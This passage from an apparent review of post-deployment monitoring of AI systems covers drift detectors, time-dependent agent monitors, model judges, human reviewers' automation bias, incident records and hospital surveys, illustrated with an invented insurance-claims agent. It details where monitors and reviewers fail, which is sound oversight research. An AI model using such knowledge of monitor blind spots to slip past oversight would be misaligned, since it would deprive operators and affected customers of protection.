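- Failures that escape containment are as likely to do harm as failures were before. Suppose 20 of 100 failures would do harm, and monitoring contains 50. The model predicts 10 harms, but if all 50 were harmless misspellings, there are still 20.
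- All the estimates come from the same kinds of failure and the same conditions, and the baseline has no detection or containment of its own. A drill on a quiet morning gives a poor estimate of t for a busy night.
- Containment comes before the harm. The insurer's two-day rework comes too late for wrong refusals.

The third failure can also work in the insurer's favour. If the monitor mainly catches the dangerous errors, it reduces harm more than the model predicts.

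Estimating these probabilities takes more trials than one might expect. In one of Srivastava's invented examples, harm follows 12 of 40 forced failures without a control and 1 of 80 with it. Based on the raw rates, 30% and 1.25%, the control appears to remove 96% of the harm. But dividing the highest plausible rate with the control by the lowest plausible rate without it gives 0.41, so the cautious conclusion is that the control removes at least 59%.

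Uncertain inputs can also make a comparison between two monitoring plans misleading. In another invented case, the expected loss over 100,000 sessions is between 1,000 and 12,000 units without monitoring. If monitoring removes 25.2% to 57.6% of that loss, it saves between 252 and 6,912 units. Someone who calculated a range for each plan separately and then subtracted one from the other would get a saving of anywhere from −7,976 to 11,576 units, and might conclude that monitoring could do more harm than good. The extremes of that range combine a low failure rate under one plan with a high one under the other, although both plans face the same failures.

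Even when the average is correct, the team can be overwhelmed on a single day. If flagged claims jumped from 60 to 600 after an update, the team that can examine 40 would reach only 7% of them, so t would fall sharply and the estimates that depend on it would no longer hold. Srivastava therefore asks organisations to describe at least one severe but plausible scenario for each serious harm, including failure of the monitoring itself. Like the rest of R-BED, the model is untested in live use.

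### Fixes also wait for a calendar

A quick alarm helps less if the repair has to wait for the next release. Security teams have a similar problem when they install patches for software. Omelchenko (2026), in *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model*, criticises teams for reporting only the average time to fix a vulnerability. If releases come every T days and each includes a fraction a of the waiting fixes, the average wait is:

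T ÷ 2 + T × (1 − a) ÷ a

The first part is half the interval between releases, and the second is the time that leftover fixes spend waiting for later releases. A team has an average wait of 30 days whether it installs the whole backlog every two months, two thirds of it every month, or 40% of it every 15 days.

These schedules give different levels of protection in Omelchenko's model, where attackers adapt while fixes wait. The model calculates how much attacker pressure the defence can withstand before small disturbances start to grow. Compared with a steady flow of fixes that has the same 30-day average, the two-monthly schedule lowers that limit by 17.4%, the monthly one by 5.2% and the 15-day one by 1.3%. Splitting the monthly release into staggered groups of machines barely helps, as the reduction is still about 5.0%.

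The inputs are invented, so the percentages illustrate a mechanism and don't measure any company's risk. They also depend on how fast attackers adapt, although the two-monthly loss stayed above 12% across a sixteenfold range of speeds. The figures don't apply to ordinary drift, such as roofers raising their prices, because those roofers aren't trying to defeat the insurer's updates. They may be more accurate for fraudsters who learn which claims the agent pays.

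The formula for the wait does apply here. Suppose the insurer checks daily and would recognise the fault at once, but releases changes to the agent only once a month. Even if each release includes every waiting fix, the repair takes another 15 days on average, and exposure rises from 70 to 370, slightly more than with monthly checks and a prompt repair. If each release includes only half of the waiting fixes, the extra wait averages 45 days and exposure reaches 970.

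A pause would protect customers during that wait, but with 1,700 claims going unsettled each day, the backlog would reach 25,500 after 15 days. The insurer therefore needs a way to make emergency fixes, such as a rollback that an engineer can carry out the same day. Omelchenko recommends measuring emergency and routine fixes separately. If half the insurer's fixes took one day and half took 31, the duty manager could not use the 16-day average to judge how long a pause is likely to last.

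## Experiments with automated monitors and human reviewers

The calculations for the insurer assume that monitors respond to faults as designed and that staff recognise the errors they see. Researchers have tested parts of both assumptions, usually one component at a time and often on public datasets instead of live systems.

### A monitor that depends on the agent's speed

In *Bistable by Construction* (June 2026), Modgil tested a continuous monitor on recordings of an AI agent fixing software bugs. The monitor keeps a score, called "frustration", which rises when the agent's actions show signs of trouble and then fades towards a baseline of 0.10, halving its distance from the baseline every 150 seconds. The alarm goes off at every step where the score is at least 0.7.

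The recordings had no timestamps, so Modgil replayed 20 runs, each 25 to 59 steps long, with artificial pauses between steps. In the table, an alarm counts as near-constant if the score was 0.7 or above for at least 90% of the steps after it first reached that level.

| Pause between steps | Runs that reached 0.7 | Runs with a near-constant alarm | Median alarms per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 | 20 | 18 |
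| 1 second | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 seconds | 19 | 17 | 16 |
| 15 seconds | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 seconds | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 seconds or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent took the same actions in every row. At the threshold, the score is 0.6 above its baseline. It loses about 0.003 during a one-second pause and about 0.15 during a 60-second pause, while the agent's actions add 0.015 to 0.036 per step on average. A fast agent therefore raises the score faster than it fades, so the score stays high. With a slow agent, each sign of trouble has mostly faded before enough others arrive.

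A much simpler monitor with the same half-life, which added a fixed amount for each error, showed the same pattern, so the model of frustration wasn't the cause. Modgil also ran a CUSUM that added 1 for each error and subtracted 0.1 at every step. It raised the same 26 alarms however long the pause was, because its formula doesn't use clock time. This doesn't show that the alarms were right.

To find out how fast a real agent acts, Modgil timed five debugging sessions with a small model, gpt-5.4-mini. The median of the 65 pauses was 1.53 seconds, and the longest was 15.87 seconds. At the median speed, the clock-time monitor's alarm would be on almost constantly. In one live session, it was on for 25 of 32 steps.

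Modgil first presented this as the pace of real coding agents, but has since narrowed the claim. In a later comparison, larger models in production software acted more slowly, and in the shorter sessions the monitor gathered too little evidence instead of too much. The 1.53 seconds therefore describes one small setup, so an organisation has to measure the pauses in its own system, and again after a change. If the insurer tried to tighten control by making staff approve each of the agent's steps, the pauses could grow from seconds to minutes and this kind of monitor would stop raising alerts.

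Modgil also tried an alarm that sounds when the score crosses 0.7 and can't sound again until the score falls below 0.5. It sounded at most three times per run under every condition. But on the one run that people had labelled, it matched none of the moments that at least two annotators had picked for stepping in. Trained annotators agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, so it isn't clear what a well-timed alarm would be.

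Counting steps doesn't guarantee useful alarms either. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that intervenes when an agent repeats itself too often or stays in the same state for five steps. On one set of programming tasks, 86% of the runs it flagged were failures, but on another only 16% were. The reported lift for the first set was 1.02. Lift is normally the share of flagged runs that fail divided by the share of all runs that fail, so flagging every run would have done almost as well.

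For the continuous layer, these results favour checks that need no history, such as a block on payments above the limit. They weaken the case for scores that accumulate over time, unless someone has tested those scores at the agent's actual speed. Clock time still matters where harm depends on it. For example, 20 wrong payments in a minute call for a faster response than 20 in a week.

### Drift detectors

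Some drift detectors need no labels because they compare only the inputs with a reference set. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five of them once a day for 30 simulated days in which nothing had changed. One of the five, the population stability index, sorts a feature's values into bins and compares the share in each bin with the share in the reference set.

| Cases per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
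|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0 |

With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average index of roughly 9 ÷ n for n cases. That is 0.18 for 50 cases, close to the usual alarm threshold of 0.2, and 0.045 for 200. The insurer can avoid the problem by comparing all 2,000 of the day's claims instead of the 50 that staff rework. But a customer group with 5% of the claims has only 100 a day, so a daily comparison for that group could set off the alarm nearly every day. A weekly batch of 700 would be large enough. This is one of the few experimental results that bear directly on the interval between checks, and it supports checking small groups less often.

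Singh's other results are less reliable. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, gave at most 0.4 false-alarm days in 30 and detected the largest shift on up to 90% of days. That false-alarm count is lower than expected, because a test at the 5% level should give about 1.5 even if it checks a single feature, and this one checked 14. Singh also writes that a stricter threshold reduced false alarms, but the counts in the tables are the same with and without it.

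Detectors that track a model's errors need labels, but they can detect when the right answers have changed. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) compared these detectors with one that uses only the model's inputs, on artificial streams of 20,000 cases with a change halfway through. The input-only detector raised no false alarms but missed every change in the right answers. Among the error-based detectors, DDM, which responds to a rising error rate, found most changes within 660 cases but had a false-alarm rate of 65%. ADWIN, which compares older results with newer ones, had a false-alarm rate of 18% but missed 60% of the changes in one type of stream. Page–Hinkley missed all the changes in that type of stream when Oda tuned it to give no false alarms on stable data.

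Oda's method, which monitors inputs and labels together, had no false alarms and no misses, with detection delays of 500 to 1,650 cases. However, Oda designed both the method and the test, and having no false alarms in 40 runs is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. The experiment on late labels depends less on who designed it. Detection took 1,300 cases with immediate labels, 2,300 when labels came 1,000 cases late and 3,300 when they came 2,000 cases late. The label delay was added in full to the detection time, as the exposure formula assumes. For the insurer, the number of labels would matter more than their lateness, because staff who rework 50 claims a day need 26 days to label 1,300.

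A larger comparison also found no detector that was best at everything. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, tested ten detectors on 16 datasets, each with nine configurations of the underlying model. ADWIN found the most changes but was prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM raised fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly. Nearly all detectors did worse when change was gradual. All ran at default settings, which probably put some at a disadvantage.

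DDM's reputation for caution here seems to contradict Oda's 65%. A preliminary test by Iovine and colleagues suggests that the difference arises because a detector's behaviour depends on the model it monitors. On the same stream, DDM averaged about 238,000 cases between false alarms with one simple model and 1,400 with another. An organisation that replaces its model should therefore recalibrate its alarms as well as retest the model, even if it doesn't change the monitoring software.

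*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports that detectors with alarm thresholds set on shuffled data had false-alarm rates between 68% and 99% when run on two real streams in their original order. Setting the thresholds on data in the original order removed the false alarms, but also nearly all the detectors' ability to find the planted fault. The false alarms arose partly because neighbouring cases resemble each other, as the insurer's claims do after a hailstorm. The false-alarm times calculated earlier for the insurer's CUSUM assume independent errors, so they could be far too optimistic. The insurer should replay past claims in order before relying on those times.

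### Estimating accuracy without labels

Because many shifts do no harm, some researchers try to detect the harm itself without labels. How often the disagreement method of Nguyen and colleagues detected harmful shifts varied with the data and the number of cases:

| Data with a harmful shift | Detected with 10 cases | With 20 | With 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 38% | 25% | 69% |
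| Everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue images | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The heart disease results varied widely between repetitions, which may explain why they were worse with 20 cases than with 10. The researchers allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, so the insurer would get about 36 false alarms a year if it ran the method daily. They note that users must choose a batch size based on how many false alarms they can tolerate.

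*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), by a partly overlapping team, compared 15 existing detectors and a new one, CALD, on 14 shifts. A shift counted as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points. Several detectors caught most of the harmful shifts only because they raised alarms for almost any change. With the better of two underlying models for each dataset, CALD flagged at least 99% of batches in six of the seven harmful shifts and 71% in the other. It also flagged at least 98% of batches in a harmless shift in bank marketing data. These rates somewhat overstate CALD's performance, because the researchers used known shifted data to choose one of its settings.

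These monitors can still miss concept drift, as described earlier. *When to Trust a PFN* puts concept drift outside CALD's scope, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a constant P(Y|X) as a common assumption of methods that estimate performance without labels.

The estimates are also too coarse for a system that is nearly always right. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), the better method's estimated error rates were mostly within 10 percentage points of the true ones. That is accurate enough to detect a collapse in performance, but not the rise from 1% to 2% that the insurer wants to notice. Rare outcomes are another problem. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that confidence scores give accurate estimates on balanced benchmark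 data but do not address the uneven class sizes common in medical imaging. The paper presents its own tool as a complement to ordinary validation, not a replacement.

### Does confidence fall when accuracy does?

A model's confidence often falls when the system gets worse, but it can stay high, and it sometimes falls when nothing is wrong. In the comparison of 14 shifts, an alarm based on the model's confidence caught 74% to 100% of batches under harmful shifts and correctly stayed silent for 0% to 78% of batches under harmless ones. In one harmless shift, on a dataset of adult incomes, the alarm sounded for every batch even though accuracy rose by 9.4 points.

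The opposite error, in which a model's confidence falls much less than its accuracy, is more dangerous. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained image classifiers on some members of a category and tested them on others, such as new species from a known order. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on three of the four groups of benchmarks, while confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points across all four. One model's accuracy on living things dropped from 89.2% to 56.8%, while its average confidence dropped from 93.4% to 84.4%.

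The researchers then damaged familiar images, for example by blurring them, until accuracy had fallen by the same amount. Average confidence fell by 17.3 points on these images, compared with 9.9 on clear images of the unfamiliar subtypes. High confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right, and recalibration can't fix that because it doesn't change the ranking of the scores. The models were image classifiers trained from scratch, and language models may behave differently. Pretraining reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it.

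At the insurer, a new type of medical bill in a neat, familiar format might barely affect the agent's confidence. So although a confidence check is useful in the daily layer as a reason to rework more claims, steady confidence doesn't justify reducing or replacing the random sample of claims that staff rework.

### Language models as judges

Since staff can rework only 50 claims a day, the insurer might ask a second language model to grade many more. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers on a comparable job by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The insurer's second model might similarly miss that a refusal letter leaves out the customer's right to appeal,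 so a fixed checklist would be a better way to catch that omission.

This test measures how many planted errors the reviewers caught, not how well they agree with human raters on ordinary work. Litvak also didn't count false positives, and pooling several judges would combine their false positives too. But the gap between 71 and 30 shows how much the results depend on the choice of judge. If the insurer switched from a judge like the best one to a judge like the worst, it would record less than half as many errors even if the agent hadn't improved.

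An update to the same judge would probably have a smaller effect. In the study of search-result grading cited earlier, which is the nearest direct evidence, one update broke 2.3% of cases with one prompt. Even that is more than the insurer's normal error rate, so an update to the judge could look like a fault in the agent. The insurer could tell the two apart by running the old and new judges on the same stored claims, already graded by staff.

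Telling a judge the error rate can also affect how much it checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed financial briefs that another AI system had drafted. It was told that looking up a line took 3 minutes and that a missed error would lose 10 hours. On those figures, checking everything took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if the error rate was above 4.5% (27 ÷ 600). The reviewer checked more when told that errors were more common, though not in the pattern the theory predicted. A judge told that the insurer's agent is right 99% of the time might therefore check less. The wording of the judge's instructions needs the same control as the agent's own prompt.

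Model judges can broaden daily and weekly checks, especially if two different models grade the same claims. These experiments don't justify letting a judge's score alone trigger a pause. The insurer first needs to know how often its judge and its claims handlers disagree, which it can measure on the 50 claims that staff already rework.

### Human reviewers

Human reviewers can also make mistakes through automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount evidence against it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with one from the general public. Participants made an identification, received advice and could then change their answer. They switched to follow wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The experiment didn't test whether people overlook a problem because the system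 fails to mention it, which is the greater worry when staff approve claims that the agent has already sorted.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they had a more favourable view of AI. If approving the agent's proposal takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, the insurer should expect its staff to miss more errors. It could ask for a short reason in both cases.

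It is uncertain how far such results apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had little stake in the task or knowledge of it. Studies of experts doing a task from their own job found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. Experienced claims handlers may therefore do better than the online experiments suggest.

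None of these studies planted errors in reviewers' ordinary work and counted how many they caught. None varied the workload or made errors as rare as they are in a system that is right 99% of the time. The experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how many claims a person can check in a day before the checks stop working. But they weaken the assumption that a human approval step is a reliable safeguard, which strengthens the case for testing reviewers in the monthly layer.

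The insurer would have to collect the missing figures itself, and the results would depend on how it designed the drill. Planting ten errors in one batch of 50 claims would make errors 20 times as common as usual, which might make reviewers more alert. Planting one error a day for 20 working days would be closer to normal conditions. If staff caught 16 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate would be about 56% to 94%. A one-month drill could therefore show that reviewers were barely checking claims, but detecting a modest decline in their catch rate would take many more drills.

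### No comparison of whole schedules

Each of these experiments tests a detector, a judge or a group of reviewers. None compares complete schedules, so they don't show how much harm a combination of daily, weekly and monthly checks prevents. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* also notes that several recent methods designed to recognise harmful shifts don't include a procedure for responding to them.

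Unlike most such experiments, Oda's also tested the response to an alarm. On one data stream where the right answers changed, a model that was never retrained ended with 60.4% accuracy, while one retrained after each alarm ended with 86.2%. On a stream where only the inputs changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by 0.2 points. The insurer would need 40 days of reworked claims to get that many labels. These results support finding out what kind of change has occurred before repairing the model, at least when the fault is not urgent.

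*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates food-assistance payments in the United States to compare combinations of checks, but not how often to run them. It assumes that AI software flags some cases for human correction, either alone or alongside ordinary human review. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions met the target error rate with AI flags alone and 25 with the combination. When it flagged all of them, the numbers were 21 and 27. Adding ordinary review at the 60% rate therefore helped more jurisdictions meet the target than raising the rate to 100%, because people could find kinds of errors that the AI couldn't detect. The detection and correction rates are assumptions, so the result supports keeping a random human sample but doesn't measure its value.

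Before trying whole schedules on live customers, the insurer could compare two of them on a copy of last year's claims. It would plant the same faults for both, keep the claims in their original order and include realistic delays for labels and staff. Counting the wrong settlements before each response, the false alarms and the hours of work would give a first estimate of which schedule is better. The replay wouldn't show how staff behave when the alarms are real and the queue is growing.

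## Incident records and surveys of practice

Records of real incidents show how monitors, staff and repair procedures work together, whereas experiments test a monitor or a reviewer alone. These records include only faults that someone noticed. Surveys of practice indicate how many organisations check their systems after launch, but their accuracy depends on what respondents know.

### Who noticed faults in Microsoft's AI services

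*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, such as Azure OpenAI, with incidents in its other cloud services. The data run from June 2020 to February 2024 and include hundreds of thousands of AI incidents and an equal number from the other services. They exclude incidents that engineers were still working on.

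| Measure | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that automated monitors reported | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Distinct monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigation, in arbitrary units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

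Microsoft's monitors for AI services were probably worse at distinguishing faults from normal operation than its monitors for other services. Lower sensitivity alone could explain why human reports were more common for AI services, but it should also have reduced false alarms, and these monitors raised more. Chen and colleagues point out that 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of the monitors were adapted from those for other kinds of service.

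The share of faults that monitors miss could be higher than 38.3%, because faults that nobody noticed left no record. It could also be lower, because a customer may report a fault shortly before a monitor would have detected it. The records come from one company and end in February 2024, so the gap may have narrowed since.

People are still needed to catch problems that automated monitors miss. One of Microsoft's monitors opens an incident if more than 4% of a service's calls fail within 60 minutes, but it doesn't count a call that succeeds and returns a wrong answer as a failure. Of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in detail, 14.5% involved invalid output. Most of these were poor answers, but in 3.8% of all the severe incidents studied, content filters malfunctioned and let harmful content through or blocked legitimate requests. Users often had to report invalid output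 themselves.

The insurer would be in a weaker position, because its customers can't always recognise a wrong decision. They will probably complain about gibberish, but they may believe a polite, mistaken refusal. Staff would therefore still need to rework the 50 claims each day, even if few customers complained.

### How engineers contained the faults

Based on the averages in the table, AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate as other incidents. Chen and colleagues also give a figure of 1.83 without explaining the difference. The paper omits the actual numbers because of Microsoft's policy and gives no detection times, so an organisation can't use it to set a deadline in hours.

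Incidents reported by monitors were mitigated faster than those reported by people. Monitors' reports often linked to a troubleshooting guide, and about 91% went to the right team at the first attempt, compared with about 86% of people's reports. But monitors may catch simpler faults, so this doesn't prove that adding monitors would speed up mitigation. Attaching instructions to each alarm takes so little effort that it is worth doing anyway.

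Engineers often contained a severe fault without repairing its cause. Bugs in code caused 21.5% of severe AI incidents, but only 7.6% of the responses were code fixes. Engineers rolled back a change in 15.2% of cases and improvised in 22.4%, for instance by blocking a user who had found a way around a limit. In another 19.7%, the service recovered without intervention. These figures support preparing rollbacks and restrictions in advance, since repairing the cause will often take longer than customers can wait.

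Low-severity incidents lasted longest because engineers left them until they had time. If the insurer rated badly worded letters as low severity, it should expect the problem to go unfixed for a while. A final deadline for minor faults would prevent them from staying open indefinitely.

Public incident databases can't supply the missing data on detection times. Sidhu and colleagues explain that these databases depend on media reports and public submissions, so they mostly contain failures that attracted attention. The European Commission's reporting template could eventually provide better data because it has separate fields for the date an incident started and the date it was detected. With enough reports, researchers could calculate how long serious incidents went unnoticed. However, the template doesn't formally define these dates, and an organisation that has just discovered a fault may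 not know when it began.

### Poor performance that clinicians couldn't see

Medicine should offer better evidence on silent failures, because hospitals often find out later what happened to a patient. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. The model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A later evaluation of 38,455 hospitalisations found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 17% of patients without sepsis. About 88% of its alerts were false.

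Those rates imply that about 66 of every 1,000 hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model would have flagged 22 of these and missed 44, while raising false alerts for about 159 other patients. A clinician who sees one alert at a time can't recognise this pattern. Someone has to compare alerts with outcomes across many patients, which is the work of systemic oversight.

The sepsis model may have performed this badly from the start. If so, a drift detector would not have raised an alert, because it compares the present with an earlier period in which the model was just as poor. Drift detection is useful only after an organisation has shown that the system works in its own setting. The insurer should therefore rework a large sample of claims in the first weeks instead of assuming that the agent's early error rate is acceptable.

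A summary figure can also hide the problem that matters to staff. *AI Monitoring*, an account from health systems convened by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes a model that predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who returns than to one who doesn't, was above the usual threshold. An oversight committee then found that the model was usually wrong when it flagged a patient as high-risk. Care teams that receive ten alerts a week and see one or two of those patients return will soon ignore the alerts.

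A hospital can also measure the wrong outcome. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an audit of a commercial algorithm that used past spending on a patient's care as a proxy for illness. Less is spent on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, so the algorithm selected too few of them for extra care. Even frequent checks of its predictions against actual spending might have shown good accuracy. The auditors found the fault by comparing its scores with patients' health. The insurer would make a similar mistake if it counted a refusal as correct whenever the customer didn't appeal.

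A model's performance may vary even when its average looks stable. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model with an AUC of about 0.70 over the 19 weeks after deployment. The AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 across periods of about five weeks, but a single review at the end would have shown only the average. Some of this variation may be chance, so it doesn't prove that the hospital should have intervened.

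Thorough testing before launch doesn't rule out such changes. According to *Validation is not enough*, testing a model on held-back data, or on data from a later period or another hospital, estimates its performance only under conditions like those in the test.

These cases show that a medical system can perform badly in routine use without staff realising it. They don't give a typical detection time, so they can't show whether weekly, monthly or quarterly checks would have been frequent enough.

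Giving a system more autonomy can also remove the information needed to check it. When radiologists report every chest X-ray, a hospital can audit discrepancies between their readings and the system's. If the AI reports "normal" X-rays without a radiologist, the hospital can no longer make that comparison for them. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could read a random selection of those X-rays. It warns against relying on reports of harm, because hospitals rarely report problems with medical devices. Any plan to let the insurer's agent settle more claims without staff approval should likewise include the cost of reviewing a random sample of them.

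### What hospitals report about their monitoring

Many US hospitals say they check their models after launch. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed an annual survey of hospitals' information technology. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records, for example to estimate a patient's risk of getting worse. The 1,587 hospitals that used it gave these answers:

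| Activity in 2024 | For all or most models | For some or a few | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Evaluated bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

About 79% evaluated or monitored at least some models after launch. Because this counts either activity, it could include both a hospital that evaluated a model once, a month after introducing it, and one that checks every day. The figures therefore don't show how often hospitals check their models, or whether practice is changing, since the survey first included this item in 2024.

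The 18% who didn't know are as informative as the 79%, because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. In some of the hospitals where that person didn't know, a clinical department may have been monitoring the models without telling them, and in others probably nobody was monitoring the models.

About half of the hospitals invited in 2024 responded. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to adjust for differences in size, location and other characteristics between hospitals that did and didn't respond. Weighting can't correct for a hospital's reluctance to admit that it doesn't monitor, so the true share of hospitals that monitor may be lower.

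*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports a lower figure, with 58.1% of hospitals conducting evaluation and monitoring after implementation in 2024. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* repeats it. This figure appears to come from the same survey as the 79% and to count only hospitals that did this for all or most of their models, so it neither contradicts nor independently confirms the 79%.

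In 74% of hospitals, more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and about a quarter of hospitals had four such people or groups.

| Accountable for evaluation | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| A committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Heads of divisions or departments | 60% |
| A committee for clinical decision support | 56% |
| A designated senior executive | 55% |
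| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

Chang and colleagues compare this with banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check models. The comparison holds only if the groups in a hospital have different tasks. The survey can't show whether they do, because it counts the accountable groups without recording what each one does.

*Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* draws on interviews and found that most of the institutions studied used improvised methods to monitor AI. One clinical informaticist recalled that their hospital monitored nothing about five years earlier, and that staff then decided to check at least once a year because they had to start somewhere. The hospital therefore chose that interval without estimating how fast a model might fail. IHI similarly found that most organisations relied on manual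 audits and periodic reviews instead of automated dashboards.

These sources report interviews and group discussions, so they can't provide a national rate. The American Hospital Association (2026) is again surveying hospitals about their adoption and use of AI this year, and its survey could provide a national rate for hospitals if it included a question about the intervals between checks. Even good data from hospitals wouldn't show what banks or public agencies do, since their systems, regulators and label delays differ.

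### What practitioners told NIST

The NIST report from March 2026 shows which problems people in several sectors encounter. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. They put total attendance at over 250, but the workshop figures they list add up to 216. One workshop was for federal staff, one for outside experts and a larger one for members of NIST's AI Consortium, including model developers, organisations that use AI and independent evaluators.

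The report sorts monitoring into six categories. The examples in the table are from the invented insurer.

| Category | What it measures | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of reworked claims that are wrong |
| Operational | Whether the service and its infrastructure stay reliable | Failed requests and slow replies |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | How long staff spend on each proposal |
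| Security | Exposure to attacks and misuse | Hidden instructions in customers' documents |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and policies | Whether refusal letters mention the right to appeal |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether some groups stop filing claims |

An organisation could use these categories to find gaps in its schedule. Each category may need checks at several intervals, so the categories don't correspond to check layers. In security, for instance, the insurer would filter documents continuously and test the filter monthly.

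Participants asked how often to re-evaluate a system and whether time or events should determine when to check it. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Other questions in the literature are what should trigger a new evaluation and when an organisation may stop evaluating. Participants also asked who should monitor, who should fix the problems found and how to avoid leaving the work to users. They wanted guidance on what to do after a monitor detects an anomaly. The published schedules and triggers described earlier offer answers to some of these questions, but without evidence from live use.

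The workshop evidence is qualitative. Staff took notes, and two reviewers sorted the comments by theme. Human factors came up relatively more often in the workshops than in the literature, and security relatively less often. That may mean researchers have neglected human factors, as Rao and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't show how often human-factor failures occur. The number of comments about cost also doesn't show how many organisations have cut their monitoring to save money. The workshops took place more than a year ago, and practice may have changed since.

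### What AI developers publish

Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety frameworks of eleven AI developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. About half described a dedicated framework for responding to incidents, with teams that review alerts and investigate. Operational detail varied widely. Amazon described security centres that run around the clock, while Cohere and OpenAI mentioned incident response plans without explaining how they work. Meta's framework focused on assessing risks before release.

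Eight of the eleven explicitly offered bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting faults. Six had clear channels for reports from users or others. These channels matter because, as Microsoft's records show, automated monitors miss many faults that people notice. But a bounty for security flaws may not cover a model that has started rejecting legitimate medical bills.

The review covers only published material, and Sidhu and colleagues caution that it doesn't reflect the full range of internal practice. A developer may do more than it publishes, or fail to do what it promises. Microsoft's policy is one of the more detailed and includes crisis managers and forensic investigators, yet customers were the first to report the Copilot fault described earlier. An outsider would need dated alerts, response times and drill results to assess practice. The insurer could ask its supplier for these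 before signing a contract.

### Cost, staff and alerts

Participants in the NIST workshops said that monitoring is expensive and qualified staff are hard to find. One said that approval for field studies, which observe how people use a system at work, can take months. IHI reports that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. It advises them to at least set a monitoring interval, specify which figures people must report, and choose thresholds that trigger a formal review.

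Automated checks also cost money to run. The main example in Srikumar and Nguyen's opinion article *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026) is Anthropic's classifiers, which look for policy violations in a model's outputs. An early version added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic reduced the added cost to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more expensive one only on what the light check flags.

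The expensive check never examines cases that the light check wrongly passes, so an organisation that copies this design still needs to check a small random sample of the unflagged cases.

Logging involves a similar trade-off. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that recording every reasoning step and tool call would be impractical for a bank that uses agents to accept new clients, and recommend fuller records where the stakes are higher. They also claim that companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets instead of risk, but offer no data for this. The insurer should log every payment and permission check for its agent, since a sample would probably omit the one payment it later needs to investigate.

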